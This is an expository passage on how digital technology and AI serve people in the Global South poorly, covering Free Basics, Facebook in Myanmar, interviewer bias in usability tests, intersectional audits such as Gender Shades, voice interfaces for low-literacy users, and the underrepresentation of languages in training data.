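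Both sides relied mostly on predictions. The phone companies told the regulator that nobody had produced evidence of harm, while Facebook's evidence of benefit came largely from tests in the Philippines and Paraguay in which phone companies had gained subscribers. Facebook had not designed the service for the activists, most of whom were urban and middle-class and worked in technology, journalism or law. A consultation based on written comments was unlikely to reach many people who were offline, so it is hard to know whether they would have preferred a few free websites to none.

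Free Basics was still live in 28 African countries in July 2019, although many observers thought the Indian ruling had ended it. Nothias found this by opening the service's website from nearly every country in Africa through a virtual private network, which lets a computer appear to be in another country. He concluded that 32 countries had had the service at some point since 2014. Facebook's own list left out some countries where it was available and included others where it was not. He gives two reasons why there was so little protest. Facebook had stopped running grand publicity campaigns and was working more with civil society groups, and African digital rights activists were busy with governments that shut down the internet or spied on their citizens.

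It is less clear how many people used the service. A post on the LSE blog about Zambia cites an eight-country survey in which fewer than four per cent of respondents used zero-rated data. Some users complained that without photographs on Facebook, they could not tell what people were commenting on. Cheap social media data bundles seemed to matter more there. Later figures suggest a much larger programme. Nothias, writing for LSE, reports that according to internal documents revealed by the *Wall Street Journal*, free access helped Facebook gain around 10 million new users a month in the second half of 2021. The documents also showed that some users of the "free" version were charged because of technical faults, at a total of about $7.8 million a month.

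Competition for new users is enough to explain why Facebook wanted such a service. The colonial comparison concerns who chose the websites and how little say the intended users had. Indian campaigners made that comparison themselves, and it helped them win. Nitin Pai, co-founder of a policy think tank, said that foreigners who tell Indians what is good for them can expect it to backfire.

### Facebook in Myanmar

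People in Myanmar had taken up Facebook eagerly, but the company could hardly read what they wrote. In 2015 it had four Burmese-speaking moderators for 7.3 million active users. Over the next few years, soldiers and Buddhist nationalists used the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. About 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh after the army began a campaign of killing and burning in August 2017. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook's response to this hate speech had been "slow and ineffective".

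Automated tools could not make up for the missing staff, partly because most phones in Myanmar used a font called Zawgyi that did not follow Unicode. Unicode is the international standard that fixes which number computers store for each character. Zawgyi used many of the same numbers but assigned some of them to different characters, and it stored the parts of a syllable in a different order. A program built for Unicode therefore reads a Zawgyi post as scrambled Burmese, and a filter for slurs may miss them. Machine translation did not help either. Reuters reported in August 2018 that Facebook's translation tool had turned a call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow.

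Programmers in Myanmar made Zawgyi because most available software could not display Burmese properly, and it worked well for people whose friends also used it. The misfit was between this local solution and tools built around an international standard. Facebook did not automatically convert text between Zawgyi and that standard until 2019.

Facebook probably hired so few Burmese speakers because Myanmar was a small advertising market. A company that staffs by revenue will neglect the languages of poor countries first, even if nobody at the company thinks less of the people who speak them. To show that something besides revenue was involved, a researcher would have to find that Facebook staffed some languages worse than others in markets of similar value. We also can't tell from the staffing figures how much of the violence better moderation would have prevented.

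### How bad news gets lost

Facebook gave its users in Myanmar a way to report hateful material, but the company acknowledged in August 2018 that they reported little of it. It blamed its own reporting tools, trouble with displaying fonts and users' unfamiliarity with its rules. Anyone at headquarters who relied on the number of reports would have underestimated the problem.

When a founding member of One Laptop per Child visited Paraguay in 2010, Paraguay Educa and the local schools "performed success" for him, as Ames describes it. They may well have believed in the success they showed him, but they also had little reason to show him problems. Funders preferred innovation to maintenance, and Paraguay Educa eventually ran out of money for the support that had kept the laptops working.

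A usability test is supposed to avoid such problems by asking users directly. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, measured how much the answers depend on who is asking. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore: 250 auto rickshaw drivers, who usually had some high-school education and earned $5 to $10 a day, and 200 students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, with 200 of the men, the interviewer played the same short music video on two identical phones. She said one phone used a new video player she was working on, and asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same.

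The interviewers were an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood and a white foreign woman who had been in Bangalore for about a month. The students spoke English, but the Indian interviewer had to translate for the foreigner when they interviewed the drivers.

Only 56 of the 200 men correctly said that the videos looked the same. Of the others, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone and 41 preferred the other phone, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Among the students, the ratio was 1.7 to 1 with the Indian interviewer and 2.3 to 1 with the foreign interviewer. Among the drivers, it was 2.1 to 1 with the Indian interviewer and 5 to 1 with the foreign interviewer.

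In the second experiment the interviewer's video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. The table gives the drivers' answers in both experiments, with 50 men in each row.

| Drivers' situation | Preferred the interviewer's video | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical videos, Indian interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Identical videos, foreigner with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
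| One video worse, interviewer claims neither | 4 (the worse one) | 38 | 8 |
| Interviewer's video worse, Indian interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Interviewer's video worse, foreigner with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |

Four out of 50 drivers preferred the worse video when nobody claimed it, and 27 did when the foreigner claimed it. Students were harder to sway, but the number who preferred it still rose from one to ten out of 50.

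The general bias toward the interviewer's phone is far too large to be chance. The extra effect of the foreigner is less certain. Dell and colleagues compared only the drivers who preferred one of the two videos. The difference between the two interviewers could easily be chance in the first experiment (p = 0.13) and only just reached the usual standard of significance in the second (p = 0.049). But this comparison may understate the effect, because it leaves out the men who saw no difference, and in the first experiment those men were right. If we count all 50 drivers in each group, 35 favoured the foreigner's phone and 19 the Indian interviewer's, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

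The cause of the gap is unclear. There was only one foreign interviewer and one Indian interviewer, so their personalities may explain some of it. The foreigner also had a translator beside her whenever she spoke to a driver, and Dell and colleagues say they cannot separate the translator's effect from that of social status. They attribute the high status of white visitors in India partly to British rule, and partly to the visitors' education, income and command of English. The result may not hold elsewhere. In research they cite from rural Kenya, people met outsiders with suspicion.

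Users' comments, which researchers often use to check whether a stated preference is real, would have been misleading in Bangalore. One student praised one of two identical videos for its better frame rate, and many men gave detailed reasons that they seemed to believe. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to hide any stake they have in a design, and to ask for facts instead of opinions or watch what people do. Cristia and colleagues had done something similar in Peru when they copied usage records from the laptops and found that programming tools made up only five per cent of the programs children had opened.

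Most researchers question people in rich countries, so they hear less from people elsewhere. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) examined papers from the CHI conference and found that 73 per cent of the findings came from Western participants, whose countries have less than 12 per cent of the world's population. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Relative to population, findings about Westerners were about twenty times as common as findings about everyone else. The share of non-Western samples had risen slightly in recent years.

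Psychology looks even narrower. According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, more than 90 per cent of participants in experiments come from the United States, Canada and a few countries in Western Europe. Research on fairness in AI has the same problem. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined 128 papers from the field's main conference between 2018 and 2022. They found that 84 per cent relied only on Western participants, and 63 per cent only on people in the United States.

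These counts show whom researchers study, but they don't show that the resulting products fit other people badly. Counting by country also hides differences within each country. The students and the rickshaw drivers in Bangalore would all count as Indians, but a company that tested its video player only on the students would have learned little about how the drivers would respond.

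## How do race, language, class, gender and literacy combine to shut people out?

The rickshaw drivers in Bangalore had less schooling, money and English than the students, so nobody can tell from that experiment which of these made them easier to sway. Disadvantages often come together like this. A researcher who studies them one at a time may attribute an effect of language to poverty, or may overlook people whose trouble comes from the combination. Intersectionality, an idea from American legal scholarship, addresses the second mistake. It holds that a combination of social positions can create a disadvantage that nobody would predict from each position separately.

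### Black women in court

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined lawsuits that Black women brought against American employers. In one, five women sued General Motors over its seniority system, which protected long-serving workers from layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women before 1964, though all of them were white. It also dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. It refused to let them combine the two claims into what it called a "super-remedy".

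Crenshaw concluded that courts like this one protected Black women only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men. She acknowledged that other courts had ruled differently, but argued that even they treated a white woman's complaint as the standard case of sex discrimination and a Black woman's as an unusual one. In her view, what Black women experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", so a court cannot find it by looking for each separately.

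Another of her cases concerns a Black woman named Moore, who sued Hughes Helicopters over promotions. The court would not let Moore represent all the women there because she had complained specifically as a Black woman, so she had to prove her case with figures on Black women alone. There were so few Black women that promoting two would have brought their number among supervisors up to the expected level, and the figures did not persuade the court. The fewer people an employer hires from a group, the harder it is to prove that the employer is excluding them. Anyone who tests software on a small group has the same difficulty.

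HCI researchers took up intersectionality in the 2010s. In 2018, researchers who had observed seven poorly equipped places of learning in three Indian states argued that designers should study the social processes that put people in their positions, and look for privileges as well as penalties. For example, a girl in a poor village may belong to the only family there that owns a computer, so a designer who looked only at her disadvantages would misjudge what she can use.

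### An average that hid a failure

The best-known numerical example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that labelled photographs of faces as male or female. In two existing collections of test photographs, 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They divided them into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types. The table gives the percentage of faces each program mislabelled in 2017.

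| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM could have advertised its program as 88 per cent accurate. Its overall error rate is the average of the four groups' rates, each weighted by the group's share of the photographs:

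(0.213 × 34.7) + (0.250 × 12.0) + (0.233 × 7.1) + (0.303 × 0.3) = 12.1

Darker-skinned women were 21 per cent of the faces but accounted for 61 per cent of the errors made by IBM's program. Checking gender or skin colour alone would have revealed only part of the problem. The error rate was 20.3 per cent for all women and 22.4 per cent for all darker-skinned people, but the program got more than a third of darker-skinned women wrong.

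Face++, made by a Chinese company, is the clearest case of skin type and gender together raising the error rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Among men, skin type made practically no difference. Among lighter-skinned people, the error rate was 0.8 per cent for men and 6.0 per cent for women (the paper's own averages imply a figure nearer 10 for women). Adding the two effects predicts an error rate of 6 to 10 per cent for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.5 per cent.

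The cause is less clear. The companies did not say what photographs they had trained their programs on. Poor photography can't be the whole explanation, because the South African portraits were of consistent quality, yet among them Microsoft's program made errors only on darker women. *Gender Shades* suggests that darker skin may have been correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a study by Muthukumar that concluded that skin type itself hardly affected the programs' decisions.

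These figures are now out of date. By 2019 the companies named in the audit had greatly reduced their gaps, especially for darker women, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Publishing separate figures for each group seems to have worked. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that gaps are also shrinking in the newest age-estimation programs.

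Later audits of other tasks did not always find the same group worst served. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested whether programs could find a face in a picture. Error rates were 9.7 per cent for darker skin and 8.5 per cent for lighter skin. The gap was widest among young men, with 27 errors on darker faces for every 20 on lighter ones.

Face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, had much larger gaps. The American standards institute NIST (2019) found that false matches were far more common for some groups than for others, though the programs varied and the fairest were among the most accurate. Verihubs, which sells identity checks, cites an extreme case from a later NIST report. At a setting where one program wrongly matched one in 25,000 pairs of Polish men aged 35 to 50, it wrongly matched about one in 35 pairs of Nigerian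 women aged 65 and over.

Such errors can put people in jail. By March 2026, face recognition had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate program might have prevented her arrest, but officers could also have prevented it by checking the video.

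### American categories in India

"Gender Shades" sorted people by skin type and gender, categories close to those that dominate American debates about discrimination. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when researchers apply such methods to India. The team, all from Google Research, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with long experience working with marginalised Indians or on social justice, and reviewed news reports and policy documents about AI systems used in India.

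Caste and religion matter at least as much as skin colour in India. Caste is a system of ranked groups that people are born into and usually marry within. Dalits, whom it places at the bottom, are about 17 per cent of the population, and Adivasis, the indigenous peoples, about 8 per cent. An auditor who tested a program by skin type would learn little about how it treats either group, because skin tone matches social groups less closely in India than in the United States. The Fitzpatrick scale of skin types is also poorly suited to such a test, because dermatologists devised it to classify sensitivity to ultraviolet light and nobody has calibrated it for the range of Indian skin tones.

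Auditors who don't know which group people belong to often rely on proxies, which are recorded details that tend to go with membership. In India, a surname can reveal caste or religion. A postcode can indicate race in segregated American cities, but it is less informative where slums and expensive houses stand side by side. One interviewee pointed out that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

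The standard measures of fairness are also hard to apply. One measure, "equal opportunity", requires a lender's program to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in every group. To check this, an auditor has to know each borrower's group and whether the borrower repaid, and has to assume that each record describes one person. Indian researchers often can't get official data broken down by group. Many women borrow other people's phones, so a phone's history may belong to several people. In household surveys, a man often answers for his wife, and the interviewer records the answers as hers.

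The interviewees also described women who borrowed in male relatives' names to avoid biased credit scoring, then repaid the loans. The lender's records would credit the men with these repayments. An audit of those records could find that men and women were treated equally, because the women who had reason to expect unfair treatment are recorded under men's names.

Other people are missing altogether, including the roughly half of Indians who had no internet access at the time, most of them women, villagers or Adivasis. Interviewees also worried about apps that collect users' reports of unsafe areas and pass them to the police. The mainly middle-class users tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum neighbourhoods as unsafe.

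Even with perfect data, India and the United States might define fairness differently. American law shaped the usual fairness measures, and American courts have banned various kinds of quota. India's constitution provides for "reservations", which set aside a share of places for Dalits, Adivasis and other groups. Nearly all the interviewees suggested reservations as a model for fair algorithms. A program that satisfied an Indian quota could easily fail the equal opportunity test, and vice versa.

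Adapting a foreign system locally does not guarantee better results. A company retrained a Western face recognition program for police stations in eight Indian states, using photographs of film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned. Interviewees described Indian AI engineers as largely men from privileged castes, with little experience of discrimination. This resembles what Lazem and colleagues called micro-colonisation. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader, and Periyar, another opponent of caste, had made a similar point long before. Sambasivan and colleagues note that both men considered colonialism older than British rule. On that view, replacing American engineers with Brahmin ones would do little to decolonise computing.

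The paper is more useful for deciding what an Indian audit should look for than for predicting what it would find, because it doesn't measure error rates by caste and relies on experts speaking about communities to which many of them may not belong. Few developers seem to have measured those error rates since. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied eight AI projects, seven of them active in India. The developers checked for inaccurate and dangerous answers but had no time or money to check for caste bias, although language models are known to reproduce caste stereotypes.

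### Online hate in Bangladesh

Platforms often moderate posts from the Global South slowly and with little understanding of their context, which affects all Bangladeshi users. *A Civics-oriented Approach to Understanding Intersectionally Marginalized Users’ Experience with Hate Speech* (Sultana, Das and colleagues, 2024) examines what ethnicity and gender add to this problem. About 98 per cent of Bangladeshis are Bengali. The researchers interviewed nine Bengali women and nine people, eight of them women, from the Chakma, Garo and Tripura minorities.

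The Bengali women described insults about their bodies and groups of five or six men commenting one after another under a woman's post. People from the minorities faced racist slurs and a rumour that their communities were cannibals. The rumour spread after several men from a minority murdered a Bengali student. A Tripura woman said friends repeated the cannibal story to her as a joke.

Some of the abuse targeted people as both women and members of a minority. Male strangers sent friend requests saying they were "interested in Chakma". A Tripura woman said this was a common problem for her friends and sisters. When a Garo woman posted about the rape of an indigenous woman and accused the army, commenters suggested that the victim had done it for money.

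Several of the women responded by locking their profiles and avoiding subjects that might attract abuse. As a result, they also lost the audience that an online business or a political campaign needs. Some thought reporting the abuse was pointless. One woman believed that Facebook acted only when many people reported the same account. The interviews can't confirm this, but if she was right, the rule would work badly for a minority, which has few members to make reports and faces a majority that can report them in return.

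The sample allows a better comparison by ethnicity than by gender. The researchers could compare minority women with Bengali women, but they spoke to only one minority man and no Bengali men, so they cannot say how often minority men receive similar abuse. All the interviewees were between 18 and 28, and the researchers found most of them at a university or through contacts there, so people with little schooling hardly appear in the study.

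### Reading, speaking and being understood

According to UNESCO, 739 million adults cannot read and write adequately, and most of them are women. In India, more than half of the women in the poorest fifth of households cannot read at all. Even people who can read a little may get worse help from a chatbot, because some models give poorer answers to users who seem less educated.

Designers have long used recorded speech, pictures and telephone keypads to let people use technology without having to read. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) summarises two early results that seem to conflict. In 2009 Sherwani and colleagues found that more people completed their tasks with a carefully designed speech interface than with an equivalent keypad interface, whether or not they read well. In 2010 Patel and colleagues reported that users preferred keypads to low-quality speech recognition. Speaking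 seems to be easier than pressing keys as long as the system recognises speech accurately.

Listening is even simpler. Kilkari, an Indian service that plays recorded health messages over the phone, has reached more than 10 million subscribers. But a system that avoids text can still confuse people, as the Liberian video kiosk did when users mistook its spoken menu for a series of orders.

Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, compared six ways of asking the same ten questions. The respondents were 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, 82 per cent of whom had at most primary schooling. Twenty-one local volunteers ran the survey in late 2025, each using a single version with 15 women.

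| How the women took the survey | Women | Volunteers | Average share of questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper form, read aloud by a volunteer | 60 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Web form with optional audio | 60 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Spoken questions on a web page, answered by tapping | 45 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Automated phone call in standard Hindi | 60 | 4 | 0.74 |
| Phone call with a slower, reassuring AI agent | 45 | 3 | 0.83 |
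| The same, with more local forms of address and sounds of listening | 45 | 3 | 0.89 |

Across all six versions, only 86 of the 315 women answered the final question. The last column does not show the share who finished.

Illiteracy cannot directly explain the low score for paper, because the women in that group did not have to read anything. The questions began with age and schooling and moved on to periods, contraception and who decides whether to have another child. Even a woman who reads well might be reluctant to discuss the later topics with a local volunteer who writes down her answers. The voice versions may have done better because they offered more privacy, or because, as in Bangalore, it matters who is asking.

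The volunteers are a bigger problem, because the study in effect compares 21 volunteers more than it compares 315 women. Maurya assigned the versions according to what was practical instead of at random, and only three or four volunteers ran each one. The most successful version could have done better because its three volunteers were more persuasive or worked in friendlier villages. Maurya found no significant differences between volunteers running the same version, which is mildly reassuring, but a test with so few volunteers could easily miss one.

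The gap between paper and the best phone call is still large enough to justify a randomised trial, and a survey team might reasonably try voice in the meantime. The evidence that local adaptation made the difference is much weaker. The gap between the last two versions could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The reassuring agent did significantly better than the plain phone call, but it differed in several ways, including slower speech, local turns of phrase and repeated reminders that the women could skip questions.

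Maurya also did not check whether the answers were true, and a soothing voice might encourage women to give any answer at all. Community health workers helped choose the voice and the forms of address, but neither they nor the women knew that they were dealing with an AI system, because Maurya feared that explaining it would cause confusion. No ethics board had approved the study either. Both facts are hard to reconcile with calling the design "value-sensitive".

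Filling in a form is harder for a machine than running a survey, because a wrong answer can make someone lose a benefit. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, is piloting a phone agent in rural Maharashtra that enrols mothers in a health programme. The agent is called FormBharo, which means "fill the form" in Hindi. One program turns the caller's speech into text, and a language model picks out the answers. Fixed rules then check the answers, such as whether a phone number has ten digits, and determine the next question. A second language model phrases that question, and another program speaks it.

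Dalmia and colleagues tested the parts on 960 simulated calls, using recordings by five Hindi-speaking women in good conditions and in poor ones, such as a noisy room. With perfect transcripts, the eleven language models filled in between 93 and 100 per cent of the fields correctly. Transcripts from real speech recognition typically lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the recogniser, and by 41 points in the worst combination. The pair of programs they chose for the first two steps got 92.5 per cent of the fields right. At that rate, if each caller answered ten questions, there would be about three wrong entries in every four calls.

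The agent may do worse with real callers, who hesitate and correct themselves, than it did with the recorded answers, which were scripted and well formed. On the other hand, the testers deliberately chose place names that are hard to recognise. Dalmia and colleagues have not published results from real calls, so we don't yet know whether the agent enrols women whom health workers would have missed. It ends the call if it repeatedly fails to understand the caller's district, so women whose speech the recogniser handles worst are the most likely to lose their chance to enrol.

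Language and illiteracy together can exclude people whom neither would exclude alone. Developers of FarmerChat, an advice service for farmers, told Dennison and colleagues in mid-2025 that language models could write Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, but that no speech recognition existed for it. A Kikuyu farmer who could read was able to type a question, and an Indian farmer who could not read was able to ask one aloud in Hindi, but a farmer who spoke only Kikuyu and could not read had no way to ask. Dialect could cause similar trouble even within a supported language. The makers of VetBot, an Indian service for livestock owners, tried to add local Tamil words one by one, gave up, and asked farmers to use "standard Tamil", which people learn mainly at school.

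A remedy for one disadvantage can also work less well for people who have another. PROMPTS, a health service for mothers in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, is used by about 350,000 women. It uses text messages so that women with basic phones do not have to pay for data. But a mother who cannot read has to ask someone to read the messages to her, and that person learns what she wanted to know.

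## Whose languages and lives are in the training data?

Developers cannot train a model on village Tamil or spoken Kikuyu until someone has written or recorded it and someone else has collected it. For text, they usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies billions of web pages and gives them away. In its July 2026 crawl, 40.6 per cent of pages were mainly in English, 1.35 per cent in Turkish, 0.70 per cent in Persian and 0.65 per cent in Arabic (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, 2026).

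Other counts give English a larger share. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, and W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts it at 49.5 per cent of websites. W3Techs counts websites and Common Crawl counts pages, so their figures can differ, and neither measures the amount of text.

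*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares slightly older Common Crawl figures with numbers of speakers and with the datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. The last column below shows each language's share of pages divided by its share of speakers.

| Language | Hugging Face data (%) | Common Crawl pages (%) | World's speakers (%) | Pages ÷ speakers |
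| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 57.4 | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Japanese | 3.1 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 0.3 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Russian | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 0.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 0.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has by far the most web pages, but Japanese and German have more per speaker. Spanish, the language of a former empire, has fewer than its share. Among these large languages, the number of pages seems to track wealth more closely than imperial history. The datasets that developers share contain a higher proportion of English than the web does, even without counting the 29.8 per cent of Hugging Face's data that is in multilingual collections that include English.

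Some very widely spoken languages do not appear in the table. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but accounts for 0.010 per cent of Common Crawl's pages. *M-GATE* (2026) attributes this small share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet.

### Javanese, Icelandic and Indonesian

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, open by contrasting Javanese, which has 68 million speakers, with Icelandic, which has 350,000. They write that Javanese content is negligible on the platforms that matter for training language models, while Icelandic has a substantial presence. They give no page counts for either.

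*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) puts Javanese below 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl. Javanese has about 194 times as many speakers as Icelandic, so Icelandic would need at most about 0.0005 per cent of the pages to match it per speaker. Khanna and Li are therefore very probably right that Icelandic has more pages per speaker. The missing counts are needed to tell whether it also has more pages in total.

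Ethnologue's 2017 table *Summary by language size* lists 84.4 million first-language speakers of Javanese and 23.2 million of Indonesian. Yet Indonesian has more than 1 per cent of Common Crawl's pages. Most Javanese speakers live in Indonesia, where schools and government offices use Indonesian, and anything they write online in Indonesian counts as Indonesian.

Colonial rule explains only part of this. Dutch officials had governed partly in Malay, but Indonesian nationalists made a form of Malay the national language. Iceland spent centuries under Danish rule, but it is now a rich state that runs its schools, courts and offices in Icelandic, and Javanese has no such state.

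### Four groups of languages

Khanna and Li wanted to find every language in the position of Javanese. They compared 7,613 living languages in four steps.

1. They measured "vitality", a language's strength among its speakers. This combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating that runs from 0 for an international language to 10 for an extinct one and depends largely on whether parents still pass the language on.
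2. They measured "digitality", its presence online. This combines Common Crawl pages, Wikipedia articles, datasets and models on Hugging Face, and entries in language archives.
3. They put both measures on a common scale and subtracted vitality from digitality to get a "representation score". A negative score means that a language has less presence online than its strength offline would suggest.
4. They divided each scale into high and low, which gives four groups.

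| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongholds | High | High | 33 |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6 |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36 |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27 |

According to the paper's methods, the line between high and low is the median, which would put half of all languages on each side. But in the reported results, 60 per cent of languages are high in vitality and 39 per cent are high in digitality.

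With median splits, Strongholds and Invisible Giants together would also be half of all languages, as would Strongholds and Digital Echoes, so there would be as many Invisible Giants as Digital Echoes. In the paper, 27 per cent of languages are Invisible Giants and 6 per cent are Digital Echoes. Ties could explain the digitality figure, because if most languages shared the lowest score, fewer than half could be above the median. But ties cannot put 60 per cent of languages above a median. The four shares also add up to 102 per cent, which is more than rounding would normally produce.

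The most likely explanation is that Khanna and Li split the languages at the mean rather than the median. They define the groups by zero lines on a chart, and researchers who standardise a score usually set its mean to zero. A few languages with enormous amounts of text would pull the mean of digitality above its median, while a tail of nearly extinct languages would pull the mean of vitality below its median. That would produce both of the odd percentages, though the paper never mentions such a split. If so, some of the difference between 27 and 6 per cent comes from where the lines are, since a median split would have made the two groups the same size.

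Khanna and Li also describe the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, which cannot be true of all of them. Ethnologue's table lists only 397 languages with at least a million first-language speakers, and many of those, such as English and Japanese, are plainly Strongholds. The median language has fewer than 10,000 speakers, so if vitality depended only on the number of speakers, a language with several thousand could count as a giant.

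In 2017, about 375 million people had a first language with fewer than a million speakers. That was slightly more than the number whose first language was English.

A map shows that languages in much of Africa have less presence online than expected from their vitality, while those in much of Europe have more. Khanna and Li interpret this as a continuation of colonial hierarchies. Differences in income, schooling and internet access would produce a similar map. Critics of colonialism can reasonably answer that colonial rule helped cause those differences, but the map cannot show how much it contributed. To find out, researchers would have to compare languages in equally poor countries with different colonial histories.

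A newer index avoids the problem of dividing lines by scoring each language from 0 to 100. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, counted six kinds of resource for 8,168 languages: large text collections, models, benchmarks (standard tests of models), translated sentence pairs, grammars and dictionaries. Of these languages, 73.6 per cent score below 10, and 44 per cent score zero. Only 210 appear in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks they checked, so a developer's claim that a model "supports" any of the others is hard to verify. The index measures whether resources exist but not how good they are, so many small languages are probably worse off than their scores suggest.

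### How a language drops out

What is missing from training data depends first on who writes online and in which language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviews 150 papers on such languages. According to one of them, people in many indigenous communities chat and use technology in English or Spanish, and the elders whose speech the community values most may have the least access to devices. People may also use a language constantly in conversation or private messages, which web crawlers do not collect.

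Even people who want to write in their own language can find it difficult to do so on a computer. *Digitally-disadvantaged languages* describes a vicious circle in which speakers who lack suitable fonts and keyboards produce little text, and developers don't build tools because there is so little text. In *Scripts That Don't Fit*, Saniya Irfan, who uses computers to study Urdu elegies, reports that many language-processing programs display right-to-left scripts incorrectly and split words in the wrong places.

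When ordinary people write little online in a language, institutions supply more of its text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) examined FineWeb2, an open collection of non-English web pages for training language models, and found that state media had published 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen pages, compared with 0.2 per cent for Chinese, which has a much larger web. A model trained on these pages therefore learns a good deal of its Uyghur from text published by state media.

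A crawler also has to find the pages. It starts from a list of addresses and follows links, so it can easily miss a site that few others link to. Since October 2024, Common Crawl has asked volunteers for the addresses of sites in languages other than English. Thom Vaughan, one of its engineers, reports that 67 people have supplied more than 4,700. That is a small number compared with billions of pages, although one good address can lead to many more.

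Next, software has to recognise the language. Common Crawl's program can identify 160 languages, so most of the world's languages cannot appear in its statistics. Such a program may also label a page in a language it cannot identify as the most similar one it can. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a collection built from the same crawls with a program that can identify many more languages. This collection has over 100 documents in each of 349 languages, compared with 132 languages in an older collection. GlotCC's developers think one reason is that they mislabelled fewer pages as larger languages.

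Training a program to identify more languages does not solve the problem, because even a low error rate can fill a rare language's collection with pages in other languages. Suppose 1,000 of a billion pages are in a small language, and the program wrongly assigns one in 10,000 of the others to it. The resulting collection will have about 100,000 wrong pages and 1,000 right ones. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem*, therefore searched for particular French-based creoles instead of trying to classify every page. They spent as little effort as possible on everything else, which let them filter a whole crawl in two hours.

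Labels can make a language seem to have less text than it does. Malay scores only 24 in Massoud and Ahmadi's index, although they attribute about 250 million speakers to it. Developers label most text in the closely related varieties of Malay as Indonesian, which ranks eleventh in the world.

Developers then filter pages for quality. Khanna and Li argue that standards of quality come from English-speaking settings and put other languages at a disadvantage. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much text such filters discard. Small languages may not be filtered for quality at all. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of this open Swiss model kept only the best-rated tenth or third of FineWeb2's documents in 20 well-supplied languages and sampled documents in the other languages at random. Random sampling avoids judging small languages by an ill-suited standard, but it lets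 in more low-quality text.

### Bibles as training data

For many languages, most of the text left after these steps is scripture. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia websites, and mostly from the Bible ones. A language model trained on such a collection will have examples of the language being used to describe shepherds and prophets, but perhaps none about clinic appointments or phone contracts. Because the scripture is translated, it contains little about the speakers' own lives.

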